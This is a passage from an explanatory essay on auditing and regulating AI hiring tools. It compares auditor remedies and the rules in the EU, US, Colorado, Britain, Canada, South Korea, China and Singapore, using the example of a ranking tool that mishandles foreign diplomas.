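Cost is a weak objection to auditing the largest developers. A $1 million audit would take 0.2% of the revenue of a company that only just meets the Illinois threshold. For the provider of a hiring tool worth €170,000, even the cheapest AAL would be absurdly expensive. It would be more realistic to have an outsider test the tool for a few days with a fixed set of CVs.

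### Which remedies would help?

Accreditation, in which an official body checks auditors' competence, would keep out the least qualified. But TÜV Rheinland was an officially designated notified body throughout the PIP affair, so accreditors need to check finished audits as well as qualifications. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the US board that oversees accounting firms, that could withdraw accreditation.

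The best evidence on who should choose and pay the auditor comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues let some factories hire their own pollution auditors as usual. Other factories were randomly assigned auditors who received a fixed fee from a central pool and knew that someone might repeat their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and their factories went on to pollute less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which mattered most. Its results also may not carry over to AI, because smoke is easier to measure than the safety of a model.

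Still, this makes **regulator-appointed auditors** the most promising remedy. Illinois can already charge large developers fees to cover the cost of running its law, and a similar fee could pay for audits. Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors under public supervision, because governments struggle to recruit experts and shouldn't hold all the power over AI oversight. A regulator could address both concerns by assigning auditors at random from a list of accredited private firms.

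Rotating auditors seems less useful for now. A new auditor has no friendships to protect or past mistakes to hide, but needs months to learn how a company works, and few firms can audit a frontier developer. In PIP's case, a successor who followed the same procedures would probably have missed the gel too.

Publishing audit results has prompted companies to improve their products at least once. After researchers reported the error rates of face analysis products from three named companies, all three released better versions. In a 2019 follow-up, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini found that errors on darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Products from Amazon and Kairos, which the original audit had not covered, still had error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% on darker-skinned women.

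Outside researchers who carry out audits need legal protection. In a 2020 case about academics who wanted to use fake profiles to test hiring websites for discrimination, a US federal court held that breaking a site's terms of service is not in itself a crime under the federal computer fraud law. A company can still close researchers' accounts or sue them for breach of contract. Brundage and colleagues suggest legal safe harbours for good-faith researchers who follow established good practice.

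Auditor liability matters most when the company that caused the harm can't pay. PIP went into liquidation in March 2010, so its certifier became an obvious target for claims. Unlimited liability could drive good auditors out of the market or make their reports too cautious to be useful. The French courts' approach avoids the worst of these effects, because the certifier's liability depends on whether it failed to follow up warning signs when it should have. The AI Act requires notified bodies to have liability insurance unless the state takes on the liability, so there should usually be money to pay such claims. But hiring tools don't need a notified body, and an applicant who sued a privately hired auditor would have to prove that a better audit would have led to an interview.

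## How do the main regulatory approaches compare?

A rejected applicant who has little chance of suing an auditor may still have rights against the employer or the software company. These rights depend heavily on where the job is. The table compares eight sets of rules as they stood in December 2026.

| Rules | What triggers a duty | Human oversight | Checks | What becomes public | Main sanction | In force? |
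|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | A use on the sensitive list, or AI in a regulated product | Provider builds controls; deployer assigns competent people | Before release, by the provider or a notified body; monitoring afterwards | Database entry for most listed uses | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
| US federal memorandum M-25-21 | A federal agency bases a weighty decision mainly on AI | Trained operators who can step in | Agency's own tests and impact assessment before use; monitoring | List of AI uses; summaries of waivers | Agency must stop using the system | Yes |
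| Colorado's SB 26-189 | A tool materially influences a decision, such as one on hiring | Human review on request after a rejection | None | Notice that the employer uses the tool | Up to $20,000 per violation | From January 2027 |
| UK | Existing data protection, equality and sector law | Safeguards if no person took a meaningful part | Data protection impact assessment; regulators can audit | Little from private employers | Up to £17.5 million or 4% of turnover under data protection law | Yes |
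| Canada's directive | A federal body automates all or part of an administrative decision | A person makes the final decision at the two highest impact levels | Impact assessment before use; expert review from Level II | Assessment and a summary of the review | Internal government measures | Yes |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | AI in a high-impact field, such as hiring | Supplier must provide for it | Supplier's own; certification encouraged | Notice to users | Up to ₩30 million | Yes, but fines suspended until at least January 2027 |
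| China | Public services that can sway opinion; ethically sensitive research | People can refuse some fully automated decisions | Security assessment and filing before launch; ethics committees | List of filed services | Suspension; fines under several laws | Yes |
| Singapore's AI Verify | Nothing, as it is voluntary | The company decides | The company's own tests, or a hired tester's | Whatever the company chooses | None | Available since 2022 |

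### Who pays the EU's fines?

The AI Act regulates a ranking tool much as the EU regulates lifts and toys. The provider has to show that the product meets the requirements before selling it, and the CE mark then allows it to be sold anywhere in the EU. None of the other rules in the table requires the seller of a hiring tool to do as much before the first applicant uses it.

The Act has a third tier of fines, besides those for banned practices and for breaches of provider or deployer duties. It sets fines of up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover for giving authorities false or misleading information. In each tier, the maximum is the higher of the two figures for large companies and the lower for small and medium-sized ones. A supermarket chain with a turnover of €2 billion could therefore be fined up to €60 million for neglecting oversight, while a software company with a turnover of €20 million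 could be fined at most €600,000 for selling it a faulty tool. This protects small firms from ruin, but it exposes the buyer to the larger fine even though the buyer is less able to repair the file reader.

### Rules that governments set for themselves

The US and Canadian federal rules cover only the government's own use of AI. Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025, applies its strictest requirements to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. AI used in hiring for federal jobs is presumed to be high-impact. Agencies must test each high-impact system, write an impact assessment that someone outside the development team reviews, train the operators, monitor results and offer people a way to appeal. They had until April 2026 to meet these requirements or stop using the system.

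An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement, for instance if it would seriously obstruct the agency's work. The officer must report waivers to the budget office, and the agency publishes a summary. This arrangement is quick and cheap, but the same organisation buys the system, assesses it and decides whether to switch it off.

Private employers in the United States mainly face discrimination law. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to cases based on unequal outcomes alone, the kind the diploma fault would produce, but applicants can still sue on their own.

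Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which has bound federal departments since 2020, has the clearest rule on when a person must decide. A department answers a questionnaire about its system, and the answers produce an impact score.

| Level | Score | Who may make the final decision |
|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | The system |
| II | 26–50% | The system |
| III | 51–75% | A person |
| IV | 76–100% | A person |

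The directive has covered decisions about the government's own staff and job applicants since 2023. Suppose a tool that ranks candidates for federal jobs scores 55%, which puts it at Level III. If the department earns at least 80% of the available mitigation points, the questionnaire takes 15% off the score. The tool then drops to Level II, and the department may let it reject applicants without a human decision.

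It is reasonable to require less human oversight for safer systems, but a department also earns mitigation points for consulting people and keeping good records, neither of which makes a ranking more accurate. The department fills in the questionnaire itself but must publish the result, so outsiders can at least dispute the answers. The rule for Levels III and IV specifies who makes the decision but doesn't ensure that this person reads the file.

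Canada's proposed AI law for private companies, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, lapsed in January 2025 when the prime minister had Parliament suspended. Some provinces have their own rules. Since January 2026, Ontario has required employers with at least 25 staff to say in public job adverts if they use AI to screen applicants.

### Colorado replaces prevention with explanation

Colorado passed the first broad state AI law in 2024 and repealed it before it took effect. The old act would have required companies to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. Its replacement, which the governor signed on 14 May 2026, drops that duty, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). It also drops impact assessments. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) traces the change to fears of overregulation, which the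 Trump administration's campaign against state AI laws and the EU's own delay both reflected.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies when a tool's output is more than a trivial factor in an important decision and affects the outcome, for example by ranking people. From January 2027, an employer must tell applicants that it uses such a tool, and a prominent public notice is enough. After rejecting an applicant, the employer has 30 days to explain the tool's role in plain language. The applicant can then correct wrong personal data and, "to the extent commercially reasonable", have a person reconsider the decision.

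The reviewer must be trained, have the authority to change the outcome, consider the available primary evidence, and not "default to the system output". Nobody can verify this last condition from a single case, since a reviewer who agrees with the tool may be right. A log of 200 reviews that never changed a decision would be better evidence that reviewers were defaulting to the tool.

Review on request takes little of an employer's time. If 5% of the 380 rejected applicants ask for it and each review takes 15 minutes, the reviewer needs less than five hours, compared with 20 hours to read every file at the start. The other 361 get no review. A baker with a foreign diploma could have the employer correct the entry that lists the certificate as missing, but not the score, because the law exempts scores and predictions from correction. Nobody then has to check whether other applicants had the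 same problem.

Colorado's attorney general must adopt detailed rules before the law takes effect, according to the office's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* (2026) describes the first draft, from August. Under the draft, a ranking is presumed to have influenced the decision if the recruiter saw it and the outcome matched it. The reviewer must be someone other than the original decision-maker and may not use AI in the review. The employer has 45 days to finish the review and must, where possible, delay the rejection until it is done. If the supplier can't give the main reasons for a low score, the employer can't lawfully use the tool. For the ranking tool, this last rule might achieve more than the right to review, because it makes employers demand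 explanations before they buy.

Business and consumer groups both objected to the draft that followed in October. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) argued that some provisions go beyond the statute and are unworkable. The Chamber wanted at least a year between the final rules and the date the first duties took effect, and complained that the state had published no estimate of the costs. EPIC, a privacy group, and two other organisations asked for stronger rules.

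Enforcement looks limited. Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties, and companies usually get 60 days to fix a violation, unless they broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. Crenshaw quotes the attorney general's office as planning to focus on "egregious and intentional violations". For the first budget year, the legislature set aside $46,190 and assumed the work would take 0.4 of a full-time post. Existing staff can help, but the office is unlikely to examine many hiring tools unprompted.

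Anti-discrimination law may put more pressure on the software company. The Colorado act divides fault between the software company and the employer according to each one's share in the violation. It also voids contract clauses that make one of them liable for the other's discrimination, so the provider of the ranking tool could not use a contract to make the supermarket chain pay for the faulty file reader.

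Colorado's new law may still face legal challenges. In May 2026, Davis Wright Tremaine warned that a lawsuit by the company x.AI could delay it (*Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026). The US attorney general also has a task force for challenging state AI laws (Skadden, *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act*, 2026). In July, a federal proposal singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which the state had already repealed (Sequeira, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, 2026).

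California's rules on automated decisions start on the same day but reach fewer employers. The rules exempt businesses below certain thresholds, such as about $28 million in revenue, and tools that leave a qualified person properly involved (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). Colorado exempts neither small employers nor nonprofits, and it covers tools that only assist a decision.

### Britain's regulators and assurance market

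In 2023, the British government chose to have existing regulators apply five broad principles in their own fields rather than pass a new AI law. A tool that ranks job applicants therefore falls under the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) when it processes personal data, and under the equality regulator and employment tribunals when it discriminates. By statute, the safeguards that apply to automated rejections depend on whether a person was meaningfully involved in the decision.

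The ICO's audits of companies that supply AI recruitment tools are among the best evidence that a regulator can use general powers to find faults in such tools without an AI act. The results, published in November 2024, showed that some tools let recruiters filter out applicants with certain protected characteristics, and others guessed people's gender and ethnicity from their names. The ICO made almost 300 recommendations, and the companies accepted all of them, at least in part. But the companies had agreed to the audits, so the worst suppliers may not have taken part.

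The government hopes that buyers will pay private firms to test AI systems where regulators don't. In 2024, it counted 524 companies in this assurance market, which was worth about £1 billion a year. In September 2025, it announced an £11 million innovation fund and plans to turn AI assurance into a recognised profession, but it did not require anyone to buy an audit.

While the EU's AI Act was still a draft, Chatham House, a London policy institute, reported that British regulators had found several problems in the AI auditing market. Auditors had no agreed standards, checked different things, and couldn't always get access to the systems, and their reports often led to too little action. More testing firms won't fix the lack of action, because a supermarket chain that gets a bad report on its ranking tool can still ignore it.

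### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, almost two years before the EU's duties for hiring tools. It covers "high-impact" AI in fields such as health care, lending and recruitment. A company that supplies such AI must manage its risks, provide for human oversight, explain results as far as technically possible and keep records of what it did. It must also tell users in advance that the product relies on such AI.

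The Act is much milder than this list suggests. Suppliers only have to try to assess the impact on people's rights, although public bodies should prefer products with such an assessment. The top fine, roughly $20,000, is less than many companies would spend to comply, and the government has suspended fines for at least the first year. When the science ministry judges whether a system is high-impact, it also considers whether a person makes the final decision. A supplier could therefore argue that its system is not high-impact because a recruiter approves the shortlist, but this argument fails in the EU.

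China has no single AI law either, and its strictest controls concern the content AI generates for the public. Companies must pass a security assessment and file with the authorities before they launch a generative AI service that could sway public opinion. By March 2025, the authorities had listed 346 such services. Under technical requirements from 2024, assessors test the service with at least 1,000 questions drawn from a bank of at least 2,000, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.

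No European standard sets a comparable pass mark for bias. China's pass mark is precise and easy to check, but that doesn't make the principle behind it good. The mark's value depends on the questions, many of which concern political content that the state wants to suppress.

Ethics review is a separate system. Since December 2023, organisations that do ethically sensitive research, including on AI, have had to set up a committee of at least seven people, which can stop a project before anyone builds a product. Outside experts do a second review of the riskiest projects, such as highly autonomous decision systems that could endanger health.

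The filing rules probably don't apply to the ranking tool if the provider sells it only to employers, but data protection law still does. The employer must assess the risks before automating decisions. If a decision greatly affects applicants, they can demand an explanation and refuse the decision if a machine alone made it. Organisations that hold data on more than 10 million people must also audit their compliance with data protection law at least every two years.

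### Singapore's voluntary tests

AI Verify, which Singapore's government launched in 2022, combines software tests of fairness, robustness and explainability with questions about a company's processes. Companies can run it on their own computers, so they don't have to hand over the model or the data. The toolkit covers 11 principles but sets no pass marks, and its makers warn that a tested system may still be biased or unsafe.

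In 2025, a pilot paired 17 organisations that used generative AI with 16 specialist testers. The testers often had to create new test data because standard benchmarks were little help in assessing a particular use, as with the diploma fault. The pilot shows that willing companies can learn from outside testers, but not what unwilling ones would do.

### One hiring tool in four places

Suppose the supermarket chain uses the tool with the diploma fault in Poland, Colorado, Britain and Singapore. In each place, the tool leaves a baker with a foreign diploma off the shortlist, and a recruiter approves the list without opening the other applicants' files.

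| | Poland | Colorado | Britain | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must someone test for bias before sale? | From December 2027, with an exception for older tools | No | No explicit duty | No |
| Must the employer disclose the tool? | For fully automated decisions; more widely from December 2027 | From January 2027 | For decisions without meaningful human involvement | No specific duty |
| Can the baker get a human review? | If the decision was fully automated and rests on contract or consent | From January 2027, where commercially reasonable | If no person took a meaningful part | No specific right |
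| Can the baker get an explanation? | For a fully automated decision; more widely from December 2027 | From January 2027, within 30 days | Limited information about an automated decision | No specific right |

Only the EU will require someone to search for bias before the tool goes on sale. But Colorado's law may help the baker more, because the right to a review there doesn't depend on whether the recruiter's click counted as human involvement. A good law would include both, since the Polish test could spare thousands of people a wrong rejection and the Colorado review could help someone whose problem no tester had thought of.

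In Singapore, the baker mostly depends on the employer's goodwill for now. Data protection law limits how the chain uses personal data, and official guidelines call for fair hiring. Parliament passed a Workplace Fairness Act in 2025 that bans several kinds of discrimination, but the government expected it to take effect only at the end of 2027. In the other three places, the baker could already sue for discrimination, but would first have to discover that the tool treats other people with foreign diplomas the same way.

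### Why the EU postponed its duties

The AI Act's duties for hiring tools and other listed uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Regulation 2026/1744 postponed them by 16 months, to December 2027, and postponed the duties for AI in regulated products by a year, from August 2027 to August 2028. The European Parliament approved the change by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that the EU published the regulation on 24 July 2026 and that it entered into force three days later.

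The legislators explain in the regulation's recitals that standards and guidance were late and that member states were slow to set up their authorities. Keeping the original date would have raised costs without good reason. In August 2026, a provider would have had to certify its own ranking tool without a harmonised standard, and in some countries the supervisory authority was not ready.

In November 2025, the European Commission originally proposed that the countdown to the duties begin once it confirmed that standards and guidance were available, with the dates that now apply as the latest possible ones. Legislators preferred fixed dates, which companies can plan around. But if the standards are late again, the EU will have to enforce the duties without them or postpone again.

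#### Costs and competitiveness

Official estimates of compliance costs are more modest than the debate about them suggests. In 2021, the Commission estimated that meeting the requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for a high-risk system worth about €170,000. Verification brings the total to €9,000 to €14,500, or 5% to 9% of the system's value. Setting up a quality management system costs far more, but one such system can cover many products.

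The Commission also expected users of high-risk systems to spend €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight. At €40 an hour, that pays for 125 to 200 hours of a recruiter's time, enough to read all 400 files for each of six to ten vacancies. A chain that hires every week would exceed the budget in a few months if its recruiters read every file. Either the estimate is too low for such employers or the Commission expected them to read much less.

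The Commission estimated that the 2025 package of digital reforms, including changes to data and cybersecurity law, would save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. Extending the simplified rules for small companies to somewhat larger ones would save at least €225 million a year. Neither figure separates out the savings from the delay or includes the harm to applicants who are wrongly rejected.

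The lack of standards is a better argument for delay than the totals. A provider that pays lawyers and engineers to interpret "appropriate" measures in 2026 may have to pay them again if the standard later defines those measures differently. Large companies can absorb the extra cost more easily than a start-up with one product.

Companies also warned that Europe would fall behind. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European firms, including Airbus, ASML and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. Their concern is plausible, but a pause does little for competitiveness if the same duties take effect later. Raposo, who considers the Act too strict, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real".

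#### People left without protection

If a chain fills 50 vacancies a month and gets 400 applications for each, its tool will rank 320,000 applications in 16 months. If 5% come from people with foreign diplomas, 16,000 applications go through the faulty file reader. Existing law gives these people some protection, but it doesn't require the provider to look for the fault.

The gap will last longer for some tools because, under the recitals, the exception for older systems depends on when the provider sold the first unit of a type and model. A provider that sells one copy in November 2027 can therefore keep selling identical copies under the exception until it significantly changes the design. The delay gives providers 16 more months to qualify products for the exception, which then gives them a reason to avoid significant design improvements.

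The same regulation weakened a duty that matters for overseers. Companies previously had to ensure that staff who work with AI know enough about it, but now they only have to take measures to support that knowledge. The legislators said they did not want to lower protection, but this change seems to do so.

In November 2025, 127 civil society groups and trade unions opposed the wider reform package, calling it a rollback of digital rights. The EU's data protection authorities accepted the practical difficulties but asked legislators to consider keeping the original date for some duties, such as transparency.

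The better compromise would have been to delay providers' duties but start employers' duties in August 2026. Providers can reasonably ask for a standard before they sign a declaration on bias or accuracy, but an employer doesn't need one to tell applicants about a ranking tool, keep its logs for six months or choose a recruiter with the time and authority to disagree with it.

### Do binding rules work better than voluntary ones?

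No study seems to compare how applicants fare under different AI laws, and most of the laws are too new for such a study. The available evidence suggests that a legal duty achieves little if nobody checks compliance.

In both New York and Britain, failing to publish required information about algorithms had few consequences. New York requires bias audits, but researchers found reports from only 18 of 391 employers. In 2024, Britain made its standard for publishing records of government algorithms mandatory for central departments, but only 33 records were public by January 2025, according to a parliamentary committee.

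Outside scrutiny did better in the Netherlands. Chatham House reports that the national audit office examined nine algorithms the government was using, and six failed on matters such as privacy, bias or management. Dutch agencies had been subject to binding data protection law for years, which gave the auditors a standard to measure against, but it took an audit to find the failures.

Companies cooperated with the ICO's recruitment audits without being fined, but they knew that the ICO could investigate and fine them. Voluntary cooperation may work best when the regulator also has enforcement powers.

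Voluntary rules have the clear advantage of speed. Singapore published guidance on AI agents in early 2026, soon after companies began using them widely, while the EU took more than three years to produce one harmonised standard under the AI Act. Singapore can also correct its guidance quickly if it turns out to be wrong.

The main argument for binding rules is commercial pressure. A provider that spends €10,000 on paired diploma tests has to charge more than a competitor that skips them, and the supermarket chain can't see the difference in a sales demonstration. Chatham House argues that binding rules let responsible firms compete on equal terms, and that voluntary commitments alone are unlikely to protect people's rights.

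Public buyers can narrow the gap without a general law. Amsterdam's standard contract requires suppliers of algorithms to explain how their systems work, which data they use and how they counter bias. The contract binds only companies that want to sell to the city, but once a provider has run the tests for Amsterdam, it can show the results to other customers at almost no extra cost.

### General or sector rules?

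Sector rules can be far more precise than a law that covers every kind of AI. The US medical device regulator can agree with a manufacturer on the sensitivity that an updated scanner must maintain, because the regulator's staff know the disease and the patients. A general law has to use words like "appropriate" and leave others to set the figures.

The EU moved slightly toward sector-specific rules in 2026. AI in machinery now falls mostly under the machinery regulation, and the Commission must add matching AI requirements to it by August 2028. Factories may benefit from dealing with one set of rules, provided the Commission meets that deadline.

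Hiring doesn't fit the sector-by-sector approach well. Supermarkets, hospitals and banks may all buy the same ranking tool, and no regulator specialises in recruitment software the way others specialise in scanners or machines. A data protection authority might find that the tool stores too much data, and an equality body might find that it rejects too many people with foreign diplomas, but neither approves the product before sale. Chatham House gives AI in workplaces as an example of a risk that sector rules can miss. Hiring seems to need a general duty to test and oversee the tool, with figures and test methods written specifically for recruitment. The EU has the general duty on paper, and New York City has a rough version of the recruitment-specific rules.
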